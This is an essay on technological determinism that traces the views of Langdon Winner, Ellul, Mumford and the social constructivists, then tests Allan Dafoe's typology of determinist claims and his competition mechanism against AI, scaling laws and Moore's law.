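# Technological determinism and AI: Langdon Winner, Allan Dafoe and the argument over inevitability

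## What technological determinism claims, and where Langdon Winner stands

Technological determinism is the view that technology develops with some independence from human choice, that it shapes society, or both. Most scholars in science and technology studies (STS), which studies how science, technology and society shape one another, reject such views. Outside the field they are common in business forecasts, journalism and now arguments about whether anybody could stop or redirect artificial intelligence. Technology and Society's *Is the AI "Revolution" the Latest Example of Technological Change Driving History?* (2026) begins with a warning from Gabrielle Hecht and Michael Thad Allen that although technology may not drive history, influential people believe it does, and their belief has real effects.

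Technological determinism covers two claims that are often confused. One is that technology develops by its own logic, with each step making the next possible or obvious, whoever the inventors are. The other is that technology shapes society, so that institutions, habits and the distribution of power follow from the tools in use. A person can hold either claim without the other. In *Autonomous Technology* (1977), the American political theorist Langdon Winner describes the inventor Hero of Alexandria, who built a primitive steam engine and a cart that ran on wooden rails. His contemporaries used the cart to wheel gods onto the stage and treated the engine as a toy. A historian could believe that Hero's inventions followed logically from earlier ones and still conclude that they did not change society. Conversely, someone may think that a few officials freely chose the layout of a road network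 and that the network, once built, shapes daily life for generations.

Both claims come in degrees. Hard determinism leaves little or no room for human choice, while soft determinism leaves much and treats technology as one strong influence among several. Winner reduced the hard form of the claim about society to two hypotheses: that a society's technical base is the fundamental condition affecting all its patterns of life, and that changes in technology are the single most important source of social change. He found very few thinkers who accepted both. One was the anthropologist Leslie White, who pictured culture as three layers, with technology at the bottom determining the social system and the philosophy above it. The economist Robert Heilbroner took a softer view, treating determinism as a problem of one historical period, in which technical change had been unleashed but the means of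 guiding it were still rudimentary.

### Ellul, Mumford and the constructivist answer

The French sociologist Jacques Ellul came close to holding both claims in their strongest form. *The Technological Society*, published in French in 1954 and in English in 1964, is about what he called *la technique*, meaning every method that people adopt for its efficiency, in offices and schools as much as in factories. He argued that once people compare methods by their results, they choose the most efficient one more or less automatically. Techniques also depend on one another, so each new one leads to more. Ellul called this growth self-augmentation. Winner saw nothing mysterious in it, because thousands of scientists and engineers each add a piece, and the growth continues even though every one of them is free to do something else.

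Lewis Mumford, the American historian and critic, accepted that technology shapes society but largely rejected the claim that it develops by an inner logic. In a 1964 essay he argued that two kinds of technology had existed side by side since the late Stone Age: an authoritarian kind, centred on large systems, which was powerful but unstable, and a democratic kind, centred on people, which was weaker but durable. If both have always been available, modern societies are not bound to the authoritarian kind, and Mumford hoped that something like a religious conversion would turn them back to the democratic one.

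From the 1980s a group of sociologists answered such sweeping accounts with close studies of how particular designs came about. They explained technologies by the choices, meanings and interests of social groups, an approach called social constructivism. Trevor Pinch and Wiebe Bijker set the pattern in 1984 with a study of the bicycle. Athletic young men liked the high-wheeled machine of the 1870s for its speed and the nerve it took to ride, while women in long skirts and older riders mainly saw the danger of falling. The air-filled tyre was introduced to reduce vibration, and racing cyclists, who did not mind the shaking, laughed at it until it began to win races. The low "safety" bicycle prevailed once enough of these groups thought it solved their problems. It now seems the natural end of a line of improvements, but in the 1880s it was one of several competing designs.

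By then scholars mostly applied the word "determinist" to other people, as a label for a layman's error that their field existed to correct. Two objections had turned them against determinism, and Winner set out both in 1977. The first is that nobody can isolate technology as the primary cause of social change, because climate, markets, religion and politics all act at the same time and also shape technology. The second is that determinism conflicts with the sense that people make choices. Chandler (1995), in a guide for students, still called it the most popular and influential theory of technology and society, though one under growing criticism from scholars.

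### Drift and sleepwalking

Winner accepted the two objections, but he wrote that using them to score a methodological or moral point and then dropping the subject puts a taboo on important questions. His best illustration comes from the anthropologist Pertti Pelto's study of the Skolt Lapps of Finland, who took up snowmobiles in the 1960s. The herders deliberately chose the machines to speed up the reindeer roundup, but they didn't choose the consequences. The stampedes the snowmobiles caused may have strained pregnant reindeer, and the herds shrank. Buying and running a snowmobile took cash, so many families sold their animals and left herding. A highly egalitarian community soon had winners, losers and, for the first time, unemployed people.

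Winner preferred the term "technological drift" to determinism for this kind of change. Many innovations, each developed for narrow reasons, interact in ways that nobody anticipated, and no institution is responsible for directing the combined result. He had little patience with the excuse that the results are unintended. He called unintended consequences "not not intended", because the original plan seldom contains anything to prevent them and industrial societies have long counted on inventions to bring benefits their makers didn't plan. People who want those benefits agree, in effect, not to ask too early where the changes will lead. Winner described this paradoxically as "a voluntary determinism".

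Drift also weakens the usual democratic remedy. Pluralist political theorists expect people who stand to lose from a change to organise against it. With a fast-moving technology, people often learn what they had at stake only after they have been harmed, when the most they can ask for is compensation.

Near the end of the book, Winner diagnoses the problem as "somnambulism (rather than determinism)", meaning that people adopt technologies without noticing that they are making choices about how to live. He argued that technology is a form of legislation because it sets the conditions under which everyone must act, and that modern citizens behave as if the American founders had slept through the constitutional convention of 1787. He proposed a modest remedy called epistemological Luddism, after the English machine-breakers, which involves dismantling or unplugging a system for a while to learn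 what it does to the people who depend on it. *Epistemological Luddism* (Nordmann, 2021) quotes him on a classroom version in which students gave up one technology for a week and wrote down what happened.

### The bridges of Long Island

Three years later, Winner published the essay that made him famous, *Do Artifacts Have Politics?* (1980). In it he rejects what he calls naive technological determinism, the idea that technology develops solely from an internal dynamic and then moulds society with nothing else intervening. He objects equally to the opposite doctrine, that only the social system around a technology counts, because taken literally it implies that technical things do not matter at all. His alternative, technological politics, holds that the design of a technology can settle a political question or favour certain political arrangements.

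The essay's best-known example concerns the design of the overpasses on Long Island's parkways. Robert Moses, who directed much of New York's public building from the 1920s to the 1970s, built about two hundred low ones. A few had as little as nine feet of clearance at the kerb, and buses stood twelve feet tall. Drawing on Robert Caro's 1974 biography of Moses, Winner wrote that Moses intended them to keep buses off the parkways. White families with cars could reach the new park at Jones Beach, while poor and black New Yorkers, who relied on buses, could not.

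The story spread through the literature for two decades before the German sociologist Bernward Joerges checked it in *Do Politics have Artefacts?* (1999). Caro's account of the motive rests on two conversations, one with an engineer who had worked for Moses and one with a planner who recalled measuring a bridge with a yardstick almost fifty years earlier. American parkways barred buses and lorries anyway, under a rule dating from the carriage drives of the nineteenth century. Joerges knew of only one exception, the road to Mount Vernon outside Washington. Long Island also had a railway and a dense network of ordinary roads, so people without cars could still reach the beaches. Engineers told him that raising the bridges would have cost a great deal for no purpose.

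This weakens the claim about effects more than the claim about intent. If the rule already kept buses off, the bridges did not exclude them. But a man who wanted to keep buses out permanently might well prefer low bridges to a rule that his successor could repeal. Moses did veto a rail extension to Jones Beach, though Joerges doubts that prejudice explains the veto. Joerges himself calls Moses "an undemocratic scoundrel". Winner (2020) repeats the story in a new preface to *The Whale and the Reactor*, but weakens confidence in the history by mistakenly placing the bridges over the Long Island Expressway, a different road that Moses built alongside the parkways to relieve congestion.

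Much of Winner's argument survives if the Moses story is wrong, because his 1980 essay has better-documented cases. In the 1880s Cyrus McCormick II spent about $500,000 on moulding machines for his reaper works in Chicago. The machines made worse castings at higher cost, and he abandoned them after three years, but by then he had used them to replace the skilled men who ran the union. Winner's argument doesn't need a hidden plot either, as the mechanical tomato harvester shows. Researchers at the University of California developed it to cut costs, and it saved five to seven dollars a ton. At more than $50,000 each, the machines suited only large farms. The number of tomato growers in California fell from about four thousand in the early 1960s to about six hundred in 1973, and by the late 1970s mechanisation had eliminated an estimated thirty-two thousand jobs.

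### Technologies that require a political order

Roads and harvesters are flexible, in that engineers could have built them differently and other people would have benefited. Winner's second kind of political artifact, which he called inherently political, lacks that flexibility, and adopting one means adopting a form of political life. Friedrich Engels made an early version of this argument in 1872, against anarchists who wanted to abolish authority. He said that even after a revolution, a cotton mill would still run to the rhythm of its steam engine, and workers would still have to submit to whoever coordinated it.

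Winner distinguishes a stronger and a weaker version of this claim. In the stronger version, a technology *requires* certain social conditions to operate. He means practical necessity, the way a ship at sea was long thought to need one captain and an obedient crew. In the weaker version, a technology is strongly *compatible* with a political arrangement and makes that arrangement easier, but not necessary. Winner also asks whether the conditions are internal to the technical system, as in Engels's mill, or extend to the society outside it.

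The atomic bomb is Winner's clearest example of a technology that requires a particular kind of authority. Because it is so destructive, it must be controlled by a centralised, rigid chain of command, closed to anything that might make its workings unpredictable. This holds for a democracy as much as for a dictatorship. The requirement applies only to how the bomb itself is managed, so a democracy can keep the bomb and remain a democracy, but it has to stop the habits of nuclear command from spreading to the rest of government.

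Solar power is an example of the weaker relation. Its advocates in the 1970s argued that small, scattered installations suit communities that want to manage their own affairs, without claiming that solar panels require democracy. Winner was cautious even about this argument. He thought the social results would depend on the particular hardware and the institutions people built around it.

Nuclear power lies between the two, and Winner argues that its use of plutonium could threaten civil liberties. If uranium ran short, the industry could recycle plutonium from spent fuel, and terrorists or criminals could steal it. Guarding the stocks, or recovering a stolen batch, might bring background checks, covert surveillance, wiretaps and even martial law, for ordinary citizens as well as plant workers. The legal analyst Russell Ayres had predicted growing pressure to remove the checks that courts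 and legislatures place on the executive. Winner concedes that nothing is required "in an absolute sense" in a world that people make and maintain, but he argues that once the plants are running, the case for restricting liberty becomes very hard to resist. France has recycled plutonium for decades and remains a democracy, which is evidence against a strict reading of "require", though it doesn't show how much the security measures have restricted liberty there.

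People can keep arguing over the design of a flexible technology after they adopt it, but with an inherently political one, the decision that matters is whether to adopt it at all. In both cases, Winner thought society has the most freedom at the very beginning, before investment, equipment and habit fix the early choices in place.

### Is Winner a determinist?

Although Winner also paid close attention to design, he criticised the constructivists. Brey notes in *Social Constructivism for Philosophers of Technology* that some philosophers, including Winner, criticised the new approach, while others borrowed from it. In his 1993 essay *Upon Opening the Black Box and Finding It Empty*, Winner charged that constructivists explain in detail where a technology came from but neglect what it does to people afterwards. He also distrusted their method of following the groups with a say in a design.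 *The Social Construction of Technology*, a later critique, records his complaint that this amounts to a pluralist picture of society. In 1977 he had already faulted pluralism for missing people who do not yet know that they have something at stake, and such people form no group for a sociologist to follow. One reply, *The Evaluative Relevance of Social Studies of Technology*, concedes that evaluating consequences had not been the main interest of most constructivists.

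Because Winner criticized constructivism, he can easily look like a determinist. Allan Dafoe, a political scientist who defended moderate forms of determinism in a 2015 article, groups him with the thinkers who regarded technology as autonomous. Parts of Winner's 1977 book support this reading. Winner called any proposal to slow or suspend research "unthinkable at present", and cited the molecular biologists who halted some of their DNA work in 1974 and 1975 and soon resumed it. But on the same page he denied that outcomes are "inevitable in any absolute sense". Much of the book also describes other people's fears, as its subtitle, *Technics-out-of-Control as a Theme in Political Thought*, indicates.

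The clearest evidence against calling Winner a determinist is his MIT Technology Review column *Prophets of Inevitability* (1998), which a Korean translation, *필연성의 예언자들* (1998), credits to him by name. The column mocks the economist Lester Thurow for describing technological change as a "tectonic force" and the *Wired* editor Kevin Kelly for announcing twelve laws of the digital age. Winner points out that household refrigerators run on electric motors instead of gas because the electric power industry swayed consumers decades ago. Here he sounds like the constructivists he had attacked five years before, and he uses their findings against claims of inevitability. He accepts only one law, the self-fulfilling prophecy, in which a trend that everyone thinks is inescapable probably becomes so. Elsewhere, he also lists belief in determinism among the causes of somnambulism.

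These texts are consistent if the two claims are kept separate. Winner denies that technology develops by a logic that people cannot alter, although he thinks they seldom try. He accepts that technology shapes society, and for a few technologies he holds a hard but conditional version of this claim. No country has to build the bomb, for example, but one that does must guard it in a certain way. Dafoe's grouping reflects Winner's general position but leaves out this condition.

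In *(How) Do Artefacts Have Politics?*, Longo and Coeckelbergh (2026) place Winner further from the view that machines act on a passive society. They argue that philosophers have read the 1980 essay in isolation and so have looked only for the direct effects of single objects. They turn to "Technologies as Forms of Life", a 1983 essay that Winner reprinted in *The Whale and the Reactor* (1986). There he borrows a term from the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein to say that telephones and cars stop being mere tools and become part of what people take for granted. Old habits also shape new devices. Programmers made early computers say "Hello", for example, because people expect a greeting. On this reading, the Moses bridges matter less for stopping buses than for helping to make segregation ordinary. Longo and Coeckelbergh repeat the bridge story without Joerges's objections, so their example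 has the same weakness.

Their more useful point is that a bridge can favour one group for generations because it stays as it is, while the algorithms that select posts on social media keep changing in response to their users. Longo and Coeckelbergh conclude that such systems have politics in a different and less settled way. If they are right, Winner's advice to choose carefully at the start needs amending for this kind of software, whose developers keep making design decisions long after the public has adopted it.

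## Dafoe's typology of determinist claims, tried on AI

Allan Dafoe came to determinism because he wanted to explain large patterns in history that nobody seems to have chosen. He began his doctorate at Cornell, in a department prominent in social constructivism, and was taught that such questions amounted to technological determinism, which no serious scholar defended. He told this story in a 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, a career advice non-profit, when he was director of frontier safety and governance at Google DeepMind.

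Dafoe (2015), in *On Technological Determinism*, describes "technological determinism" as mainly a critic's term, which scholars use to dismiss certain kinds of claim. To check how common that attitude was, he searched Google Scholar for the phrase in three leading STS journals and reviewed the twenty highest-ranked results from each. Because all sixty works come from STS journals, they leave out most of the economists and political scientists who study long-run change. The number of scholars who use the term dismissively also can't show whether determinist claims are true.

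Dafoe wanted to use "technological determinism" for any claim that emphasizes technology's independence or its power over society more than rival claims do. Treating determinism as a yes-or-no question makes it easy to refute the extreme version, which hardly anybody holds, and assume the moderate versions are refuted too. If determinism is a matter of degree, one can ask how much room for choice a particular claim leaves, and under what conditions. But this makes the label very broad, so that it covers even Winner's argument that a designer can build politics into a bridge.

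### What counts as technology

Part of the disagreement is over what "technology" means. Dafoe defines it by its function, and includes artifacts, techniques, institutions and the sociotechnical systems in which these work together with people. A definition limited to material objects would include a musket but not the drill that teaches soldiers to fire together, although an army needs both. Dafoe's broader definition fits older writers such as Ellul, whose *technique* included office methods. It also fits the trends Dafoe hoped to explain, which concern what technologies do, such as how fast people can travel or how much energy a civilisation can use.

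Because the definition counts institutions as technology, it makes it partly true by definition that technology shapes society. It is also hard to apply because people disagree about what a device is for. In *Knowing Machines*, the sociologist Donald MacKenzie (1996) insists that anyone who calls a technology the best must answer the question "Best for whom?" The weapons laboratories, codebreakers and weather bureaus that bought supercomputers all wanted fast ones, but they meant subtly different things by "fast".

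### From deliberate design to the magnificent bribe

Technological politics leaves the most room for choice, because someone chooses the design. Dafoe's examples are the straight boulevards of Paris, which helped cavalry reach riots, and the low bridges that Robert Moses "allegedly" built. A claim of this kind fails if the design made no difference to what people did, which is roughly Joerges's objection to the bridge story.

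Dafoe's AI example is the recommendation algorithm, which selects what users of a social network see. His interviewer, Rob Wiblin, suggested that Twitter encouraged political tribes to gang up on one another by making it easy to quote and mock a post. Dafoe agreed that such design choices profoundly affect public debate. Neither cited measurements. A platform could test the claim by changing the ranking for some users, and unchanged behaviour would count against it.

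Technological momentum, an idea from the historian Thomas Hughes, holds that established systems become hard to change because of sunk costs, standards and the interests that grow up around them. Dafoe gives the example of American cities, where it is difficult to create a dense, walkable centre after planners have spread the city out for cars. Technological frames also narrow choice, because engineers who share goals, theories and working habits come to see some solutions as obvious and overlook others.

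To show that momentum mattered, one needs an alternative that people could realistically have taken early on, and Dafoe doubts there often was one. Some people argue that electric cars or wind power would have succeeded sooner with more investment, but he thinks costs and benefits would probably have led to much the same path anyway. MacKenzie, drawing on the economists Brian Arthur and Paul David, gives a reason to be less sure. A technology that people adopt early attracts more research and improves while its rivals stagnate, so its superiority today is poor evidence that it was superior at the start.

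Dafoe gives no AI example of either momentum or frames. He advises people about to invest heavily in new infrastructure to ask whether the sunk costs will make it harder to change course later, but he doesn't say whether this has already happened with AI.

People can lose control through unintended consequences even though nothing is fixed. Winner called this process drift, and Dafoe borrows his image of a "sea of unintended consequences". This is an odd sort of determinism, since nobody could predict the outcome. Evidence against it would be consequences that people foresaw and accepted, or noticed and corrected before they did much harm. Wiblin believes the side effects of new technologies have generally become smaller over time.

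Dafoe's closest AI case comes from another part of the interview, about cooperation between AI systems. In the flash crash of 2010, trading algorithms that each made sense in normal conditions reacted to one another and set off a huge stock market sell-off. He concedes these programs were not sophisticated AI. By his account, emergency rules then stopped trading and allowed the exchanges to undo the trades. The crash supports the claim that interacting programs can surprise the people who run them, but it also suggests that people can recover quickly when they have prepared a way to stop the programs.

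Trends that seem to follow an internal logic leave even less room for human choice. Archaeologists generally find simpler societies the deeper they dig, and it is hard to imagine nuclear power arriving before coal. Dafoe adds that over the centuries transport has become faster, buildings taller and materials more durable. He doubts that such trends are simply the sum of what people wanted, because some were unwelcome. The evidence suggests, for example, that farming left the typical person in worse health for most of the time between its invention and the Industrial Revolution.

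Dafoe's AI example here is the timing of neural networks, programs that learn by adjusting many numerical settings. Researchers knew how to train them by gradient descent, which repeatedly nudges the settings to reduce the program's errors, long before the method had much impact. Dafoe thinks it could not have had that impact until computing was cheap enough. He also argues that the breakthrough could not have come much later, because once computing is very cheap, any doctoral student can experiment, and somebody would have hit on the idea. On this view, a breakthrough is likely to happen within a certain period, whoever makes it.

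The claim that the window opens is easier to defend than the claim that it closes. A program that needs more computing than anyone can afford will not work, however clever its inventor. But useful inventions can come long after they become possible. Dafoe's own example is the seat belt, which he says people could in principle have invented before the car, yet drivers waited decades for it. Perhaps the window closes quickly only when many people stand to gain from the invention, which would be more true of a method for making computers more capable than of a safety device.

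The last type, the magnificent bribe, comes from Mumford's 1964 essay. It leaves people the least agency because it affects what they want, so that those who accept the bargain have no wish to resist. Mumford thought that large technical systems offer ordinary people food, transport, medicine and entertainment on a scale once reserved for a few, on condition that they take what the system provides and ask for nothing else. This is hard to test because people who have taken the bribe behave the same way as people who are simply content. The claim would look weaker if people often gave up such comforts to keep control of their lives. The Amish, whose congregations decide which machines to allow, do this, but they are a small group. When Dafoe went through the types in 2025, he left out the bribe and gave no AI case for it.

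### Close studies and long views

Dafoe believes that determinists and constructivists disagree partly because they work at different scales. In 1988 the historian Thomas Misa reviewed a decade of writing on technology and found that large-scale studies give machines a causal role in history, while close studies do not. Dafoe considers this finding robust. Business historians, for example, stressed how technology had determined the structure of the modern company, while labour historians described workers who altered or rejected the machines that managers tried to introduce, or blunted their effects.

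It does not show which side sees better. A sociologist who spends a year in a laboratory watches people argue and decide, but is unlikely to witness the rare war that forces a whole country to change its methods. A historian who covers ten centuries loses sight of the people who argued for something else, and may credit technology with what the winners did. Misa holds the historians responsible, writing that they "deploy the Machine to make history". Writing about technology in organisations, Leonardi and Stephen Barley (2010) find the opposite bias in researchers who had played down material things and power to counteract an earlier determinism.

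Two of Dafoe's analogies are meant to show that both sides can be right. In the first, a traffic jam travels backwards along a motorway while every car in it moves forwards, so somebody who followed only the drivers would miss the jam's movement. In the second, researchers in an imaginary science of waves study the wind or throw rocks into the water. An eccentric who has travelled the world reports that the water is highest when the Moon is overhead, but he can't explain why. His colleagues may fairly ask him for a mechanism, but they would be wrong to dismiss the pattern because he lacks one.

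Even if both sides are right, the large pattern may not limit anybody's choice. A fishmonger may know almost exactly how much cod he will sell on a Friday, though each customer is still free to buy something else. A pattern constrains people only if something undoes or punishes departures from it. Dafoe thinks this sometimes happens, and he points out that the German and Japanese economies returned to their pre-war paths within a decade of the devastation of the Second World War. But millions of people also wanted recovery and worked for it, so the example can't show that a structure would have produced it against their wishes. Dafoe accepts that the patterns need a mechanism, and he proposes military and economic competition.

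The two analogies also have different practical implications. Sailors cannot hold back the tide by agreeing to act together. A city can reduce a traffic jam with road charges or lower speed limits, even though drivers cannot escape it individually. If AI development is more like traffic, a rule that binds every company could achieve a great deal, even though a company that slows down alone may achieve very little.

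MacKenzie (1988), in *'Micro' Versus 'Macro' Sociologies of Science and Technology*, argued that scholars should not set the micro and macro scales against each other. He thought they should explain how something local comes to hold elsewhere, and used the construction of accuracy figures for nuclear missiles as his example. Few scholars have managed to connect the scales. Brey (2003) calls this difficulty the major obstacle to combining close studies of technology with broad theories of modern society. The difficulty matters for Dafoe's argument because people, unlike water pulled by the Moon, know about the trends they are part of and plan accordingly.

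### Moore's law as a plan

In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, predicted that the number of components on a microchip would keep doubling every year. Dafoe finds the regularity of the growth that followed astounding, because it lets people predict chip density years in advance. MacKenzie argues that such trends persist partly because people believe they will. He objected to economists who called them "natural trajectories", as if technology, like a stone once thrown, followed only the laws of physics.

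His best evidence comes from supercomputers. From the mid-1960s to the early 1980s, the industry broadly agreed on how quickly speeds would rise, for instance tenfold every five years, and designers used the estimate to decide how fast their next machine had to be. The designer of the ETA10 told MacKenzie that he had aimed for ten times the speed of its predecessor. He learned that better chips would probably provide a factor of four, so he added enough parallel processors to provide the remaining factor of 2.5. The forecast also limited how fast a machine designers aimed for, because a faster one would have been riskier to build and few supercomputers sold for more than $20 million.

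MacKenzie had complained that nobody had studied what lay behind Moore's law. Mollick (2006) did so and found that the law seemed so accurate partly because people kept revising it. Moore based his original forecast on a graph with five points. In 1975 he lengthened the doubling time to about two years, because he expected a new kind of memory chip to leave little room for further gains from clever circuit design. The new chip failed because it was sensitive to natural background radiation, and the slower rate set in even sooner than he had forecast. Around the same time, the industry began to plot the law using memory chips, which were the densest available, and dropped microprocessors, which would have fallen below the curve. Chips did become far denser throughout this period, but it took several successive versions of the law to describe their growth.

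Companies also worked hard to keep to the curve. According to Lécuyer's *Driving Semiconductor Innovation* (2020), Moore used his law to drive his own firms' research, sell chips and beat competitors. Intel could stay on schedule only if other companies developed the necessary materials and equipment, so Moore and his associates promoted the law throughout the industry and set up national and then international roadmaps that fixed the pace of innovation. Bits&Chips' *Gordon Moore (1929-2023) saw the future* quotes Moore as saying that the law "almost drove the semiconductor industry rather than just recording its progress".

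Dafoe could accept most of this and still have an answer. MacKenzie acknowledges that belief alone is not enough. In the 1960s people widely expected airliners to keep getting faster, but airliners did not. Moore's forecast could come true only because the materials allowed it and customers kept buying. The supercomputer designers planned around such forecasts to keep up with their competitors, which suggests that competitive pressure acted through the forecasts. Prophecy also cannot explain the oldest trends, because Bronze Age societies had no technology roadmaps and later societies still tended to be more complex.

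The constructivist reply does more to weaken the argument from precision. A smooth curve is weak evidence that technology advances on its own timetable if an industry has been following and adjusting that timetable. MacKenzie's study of missiles shows why this matters politically. Some people thought greater accuracy was dangerous because it might tempt a government to strike first. They often felt unable to oppose it because they assumed it was inevitable and that no arms control agreement could stop it, and their silence helped to make it happen.

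### Scaling laws

Dafoe calls scaling laws "our generation's Moore's law". A scaling law describes how a model's error falls predictably as developers make it larger and train it with more data and computing power. He says these laws seem to let people predict years in advance how large models will be and how well they will perform.

For a given training method, the relation between computing and error does not depend on what investors believe or how much companies spend. The size of the models in a particular year does depend on that spending, so a scaling law alone cannot predict it. MacKenzie's argument applies to the spending. A company that trusts the curve has a reason to pay for a larger model, and if that model performs as expected, other companies have more reason to trust the curve too.

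Neural networks, which weren't practical until computing became cheap, are a mixed case for the same reason. No one could have made them useful on the machines of the 1960s. But computing became cheap partly because chip makers worked to keep up with Moore's law, so when neural networks became practical depended partly on the industry's plans.

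## Competition as the mechanism, and whether it holds for AI

Dafoe builds his mechanism on a general idea he calls sociotechnical selectionism. People combine tools, skills and institutions in different ways, and some combinations spread further than others because their users grow richer, conquer their neighbours or attract imitators. Nobody has to want the overall result. The idea alone rules out very little, since fashions and religions also vary and spread unequally. It becomes a form of determinism only when something people can't easily change determines what spreads.

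Dafoe thinks military and economic competition often decides how societies organise themselves around technology. This narrower theory, military–economic adaptationism, applies when competition is intense and lasting, technology makes new ways of organising society possible, and some of those ways are better for winning wars or producing wealth. Groups that adopt a winning form gain resources, and the rest have to copy it or lose ground. Over a long period, societies come to share the features that competition rewards, whatever their members would have preferred.

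The historian Lynn White wrote in 1962 that a new device opens a door but compels nobody to enter. Dafoe replies, in a point he repeated to 80,000 Hours, that military and economic competition "forces us through". He accepts that people have a good deal of freedom on a small scale. A few artists can invent whatever style they like, but to spread it everywhere they will need money and will have to avoid provoking stronger groups. In his thesis he put the natural environment above military and economic competition, because a society that beats its rivals can still ruin the land it lives on.

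An invented example shows how slowly such a process can work. Suppose the groups using a new technology hold 5% of a region's resources and grow by 3% a year, while everyone else grows by 1%. The adopters' share is 5.09% after one year, about 27% after 100 years and about 73% after 200. A close study lasting a year could easily miss the trend. The pace depends heavily on the size of the advantage. At 3% growth the adopters need about 150 years to reach half of all resources, but at 11% they need about 31.

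People usually adapt to competition before they lose. A government that expects a war, for example, buys new weapons before the war starts. Dafoe calls this adaptation to an anticipated pressure "vicarious selection". He took the term from a historian of aviation, who had noticed that engineers test wings in a wind tunnel and discard the bad ones there, rather than crashing aeroplanes to find a good one. Vicarious selection helps to explain why close studies find so little military competition, since wars are rare but preparing for them is common.

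It also makes the theory harder to test. Dafoe concedes that one could equally attribute the behaviour to an ideology of capitalism or military greatness. A government's picture of its rivals can also be much less accurate than a wind tunnel test. In the late 1950s many American politicians wrongly believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles, and the United States built more of its own to catch up.

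### Japan and Britain

Dafoe looked for a society that had given up a useful weapon, and chose Japan under the Tokugawa shoguns, who ruled from 1603 to 1868. By his account, the shogunate gathered the country's gunsmiths in one place and paid them not to make guns, until the Japanese had lost the skill. In 1853 US Commodore Matthew Perry arrived in steamships to demand trade. He demonstrated his cannon and gave the Japanese white flags to signal when they wanted a bombardment to stop. When asked whether he would bring his ships when he returned, he said he would bring more. Fifteen years of upheaval followed, and the government that emerged set out to learn every industrial skill the West had.

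Historians of Japan doubt that the country gave up guns so completely. David Howell, for example, describes how farmers kept them throughout the period to protect their crops from wild animals. The shogunate and the regional lords also kept gunners. But Japanese firearms changed little for two centuries, and most were still matchlocks when Perry arrived. The case is therefore better evidence that a weapon can stop developing than that a society can renounce one.

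The Japanese case fits the theory quite well in that form. The shoguns had ended a long civil war, so lords no longer needed better guns to survive, and the sea kept foreign armies away. Rob Wiblin, Dafoe's interviewer, doubted that a state on the Asian steppe could have done the same. Still, a political settlement had removed most of the competitive pressure from a whole country and given its people a choice for more than two hundred years. Japan also survived falling behind. It lost control of its trade for several decades, but it copied Western industry and by 1905 had defeated Russia in a war.

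Dafoe's British case comes from Thomas Hughes, the historian who developed the idea of technological momentum. Britain at first made its electricity in small local plants, which Hughes thought suited a country attached to local government. In his 2015 article, Dafoe says that the disadvantages of this arrangement became too great in the First World War, but in the 2025 interview he says it was the Second. The First is correct, since Hughes's history of electrification, *Networks of Power*, ends in 1930, and in 1926 Parliament set up the board that built the national grid.

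Other accounts agree that the First World War mattered. According to Invention & Technology's *The Industrial Revolution That Never Came*, wartime energy shortages led governments to pay for connecting large power plants, and a British act of 1919 encouraged more such connections. Coleman (2019), in *Security of Supply*, argues that British governments have pursued electrification for energy security ever since that war, and criticises histories that explain it by efficiency alone. But Parliament created the grid eight years after the war ended, and connecting the plants also promised cheaper power. We can't tell from the British case how much of the change came from fear of another war and how much from the wish to save money.

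### Evidence from many societies

Two cases chosen to illustrate a theory cannot show how often it holds. In *Rise of the war machines*, Turchin, Hoyer and colleagues (2021) used a much larger sample from Seshat, a databank of historical and archaeological records. The sample covers 373 societies that occupied 35 small regions around the world at various times before the Industrial Revolution. They recorded which of 46 military technologies each society used and combined the results into a score. They then tested which conditions in one century predicted the score in the next.

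A region's earlier score was by far the best predictor of its later score. The spread of iron and cavalry also mattered, as did world population, closeness to the Silk Routes, and sharing a language or language family with well-armed societies. The size of a state and the sophistication of its government made no detectable difference. This fits Dafoe's argument, because it suggests that a society's weapons depended more on its contacts and rivals than on its own institutions.

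However, Turchin and colleagues did not measure competition directly. A society near the Silk Routes faced more dangerous neighbours, but it also heard about more inventions. Conquest by an empire could raise a region's score just as a local arms race could. And because the data have only one observation per century, a society's refusal of a weapon for fifty years could easily go unrecorded. Much of the other statistical work on these questions relies on the same records. *Cliodynamics in indexed scientific literature (2003–2026)*, a review of mathematical approaches to history, found eight quantitative studies of social complexity, six of which used Seshat.

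*Technological change and the international system* comes closer to a direct test. It compares periods over the past two hundred years when a few states held most of the power with periods when power was more dispersed, and assumes that states compete harder when power is dispersed. Countries adopted new technologies faster in the periods of dispersed power, and changes in the distribution of power came before changes in the rate of adoption. Government policies to promote technology were also related to worries about foreign competition. This is good evidence that competition affects how fast technology spreads, but it doesn't show that a technology would never have spread without competition.

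Dafoe's theory covers whole societies as well as weapons. He returned to societies in *Anarchy as Architect* (2024), written with Morgan MacInnes and Ben Garfinkel, which examines how competitive pressure and technology shape the internal structure of states. In international relations, "anarchy" means the absence of any government above states.

Competition does not always push states towards the same structure. *War interaction capacity and the structures of state systems* concludes that it produces larger and more centralised states where states are densely packed, but larger and more decentralised empires where they are sparse. It also questions the familiar argument that foreign threats make rulers extract more from their subjects, since rulers with rivals at home will take as much as they can anyway. Predicting what kind of state will win therefore requires knowing a good deal about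 the surroundings, not just that competition is fierce.

### When the pressure is weak

Dafoe set limits on the theory. In 2015 he wrote that military competition had weakened, and he still thought so ten years later, though he added that a warning about losing ground to an adversary can influence domestic politics. He considers regulated markets the least deterministic setting. A factory that dumps its waste in a river can undercut cleaner rivals unless the government stops all of them from dumping. Companies in such a market still compete, but the law changes what they must do to win.

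He also warned that stories about adaptation can become unfalsifiable. A researcher can conclude that competition was strong if a country buys guns and weak if it keeps its swords. To avoid this, the researcher has to measure the competition and say which form should win before looking at the result.

Whether the theory holds for AI therefore depends on how much a company or country would lose by holding back, and how soon. In the invented example, a country that stayed out for ten years would end up about 18% poorer than an otherwise identical country that adopted AI and grew at 3% a year. Many voters might accept that loss for the sake of safety or jobs. If the adopter grew at 11% a year, the country that stayed out would end up about 61% poorer, and if AI also decided wars, its government might not dare to wait even a year.

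It also matters whether latecomers can buy or copy the technology, as Japan did, and whether rivals can agree on rules and check that everyone keeps them. Competition between two great powers is harder to restrain than competition between two companies in the same country, because the powers have no shared government that can bind them both. A theory that fits an arms race between the United States and China may therefore fit a race between two Californian companies much less well.

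### The hard version

Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), in *The future of AI is already written*, allow much less room for such conditions. They claim that humanity will develop roughly the same technologies in roughly the same order whatever anybody decides, and they compare this development to a stream running into a valley, which barriers can delay but not stop. They founded Mechanize, a company that aims to automate the whole economy, and their essay ends by advertising for software engineers. This gives them a commercial reason to want readers to find automation inevitable, though it does not make their arguments wrong.

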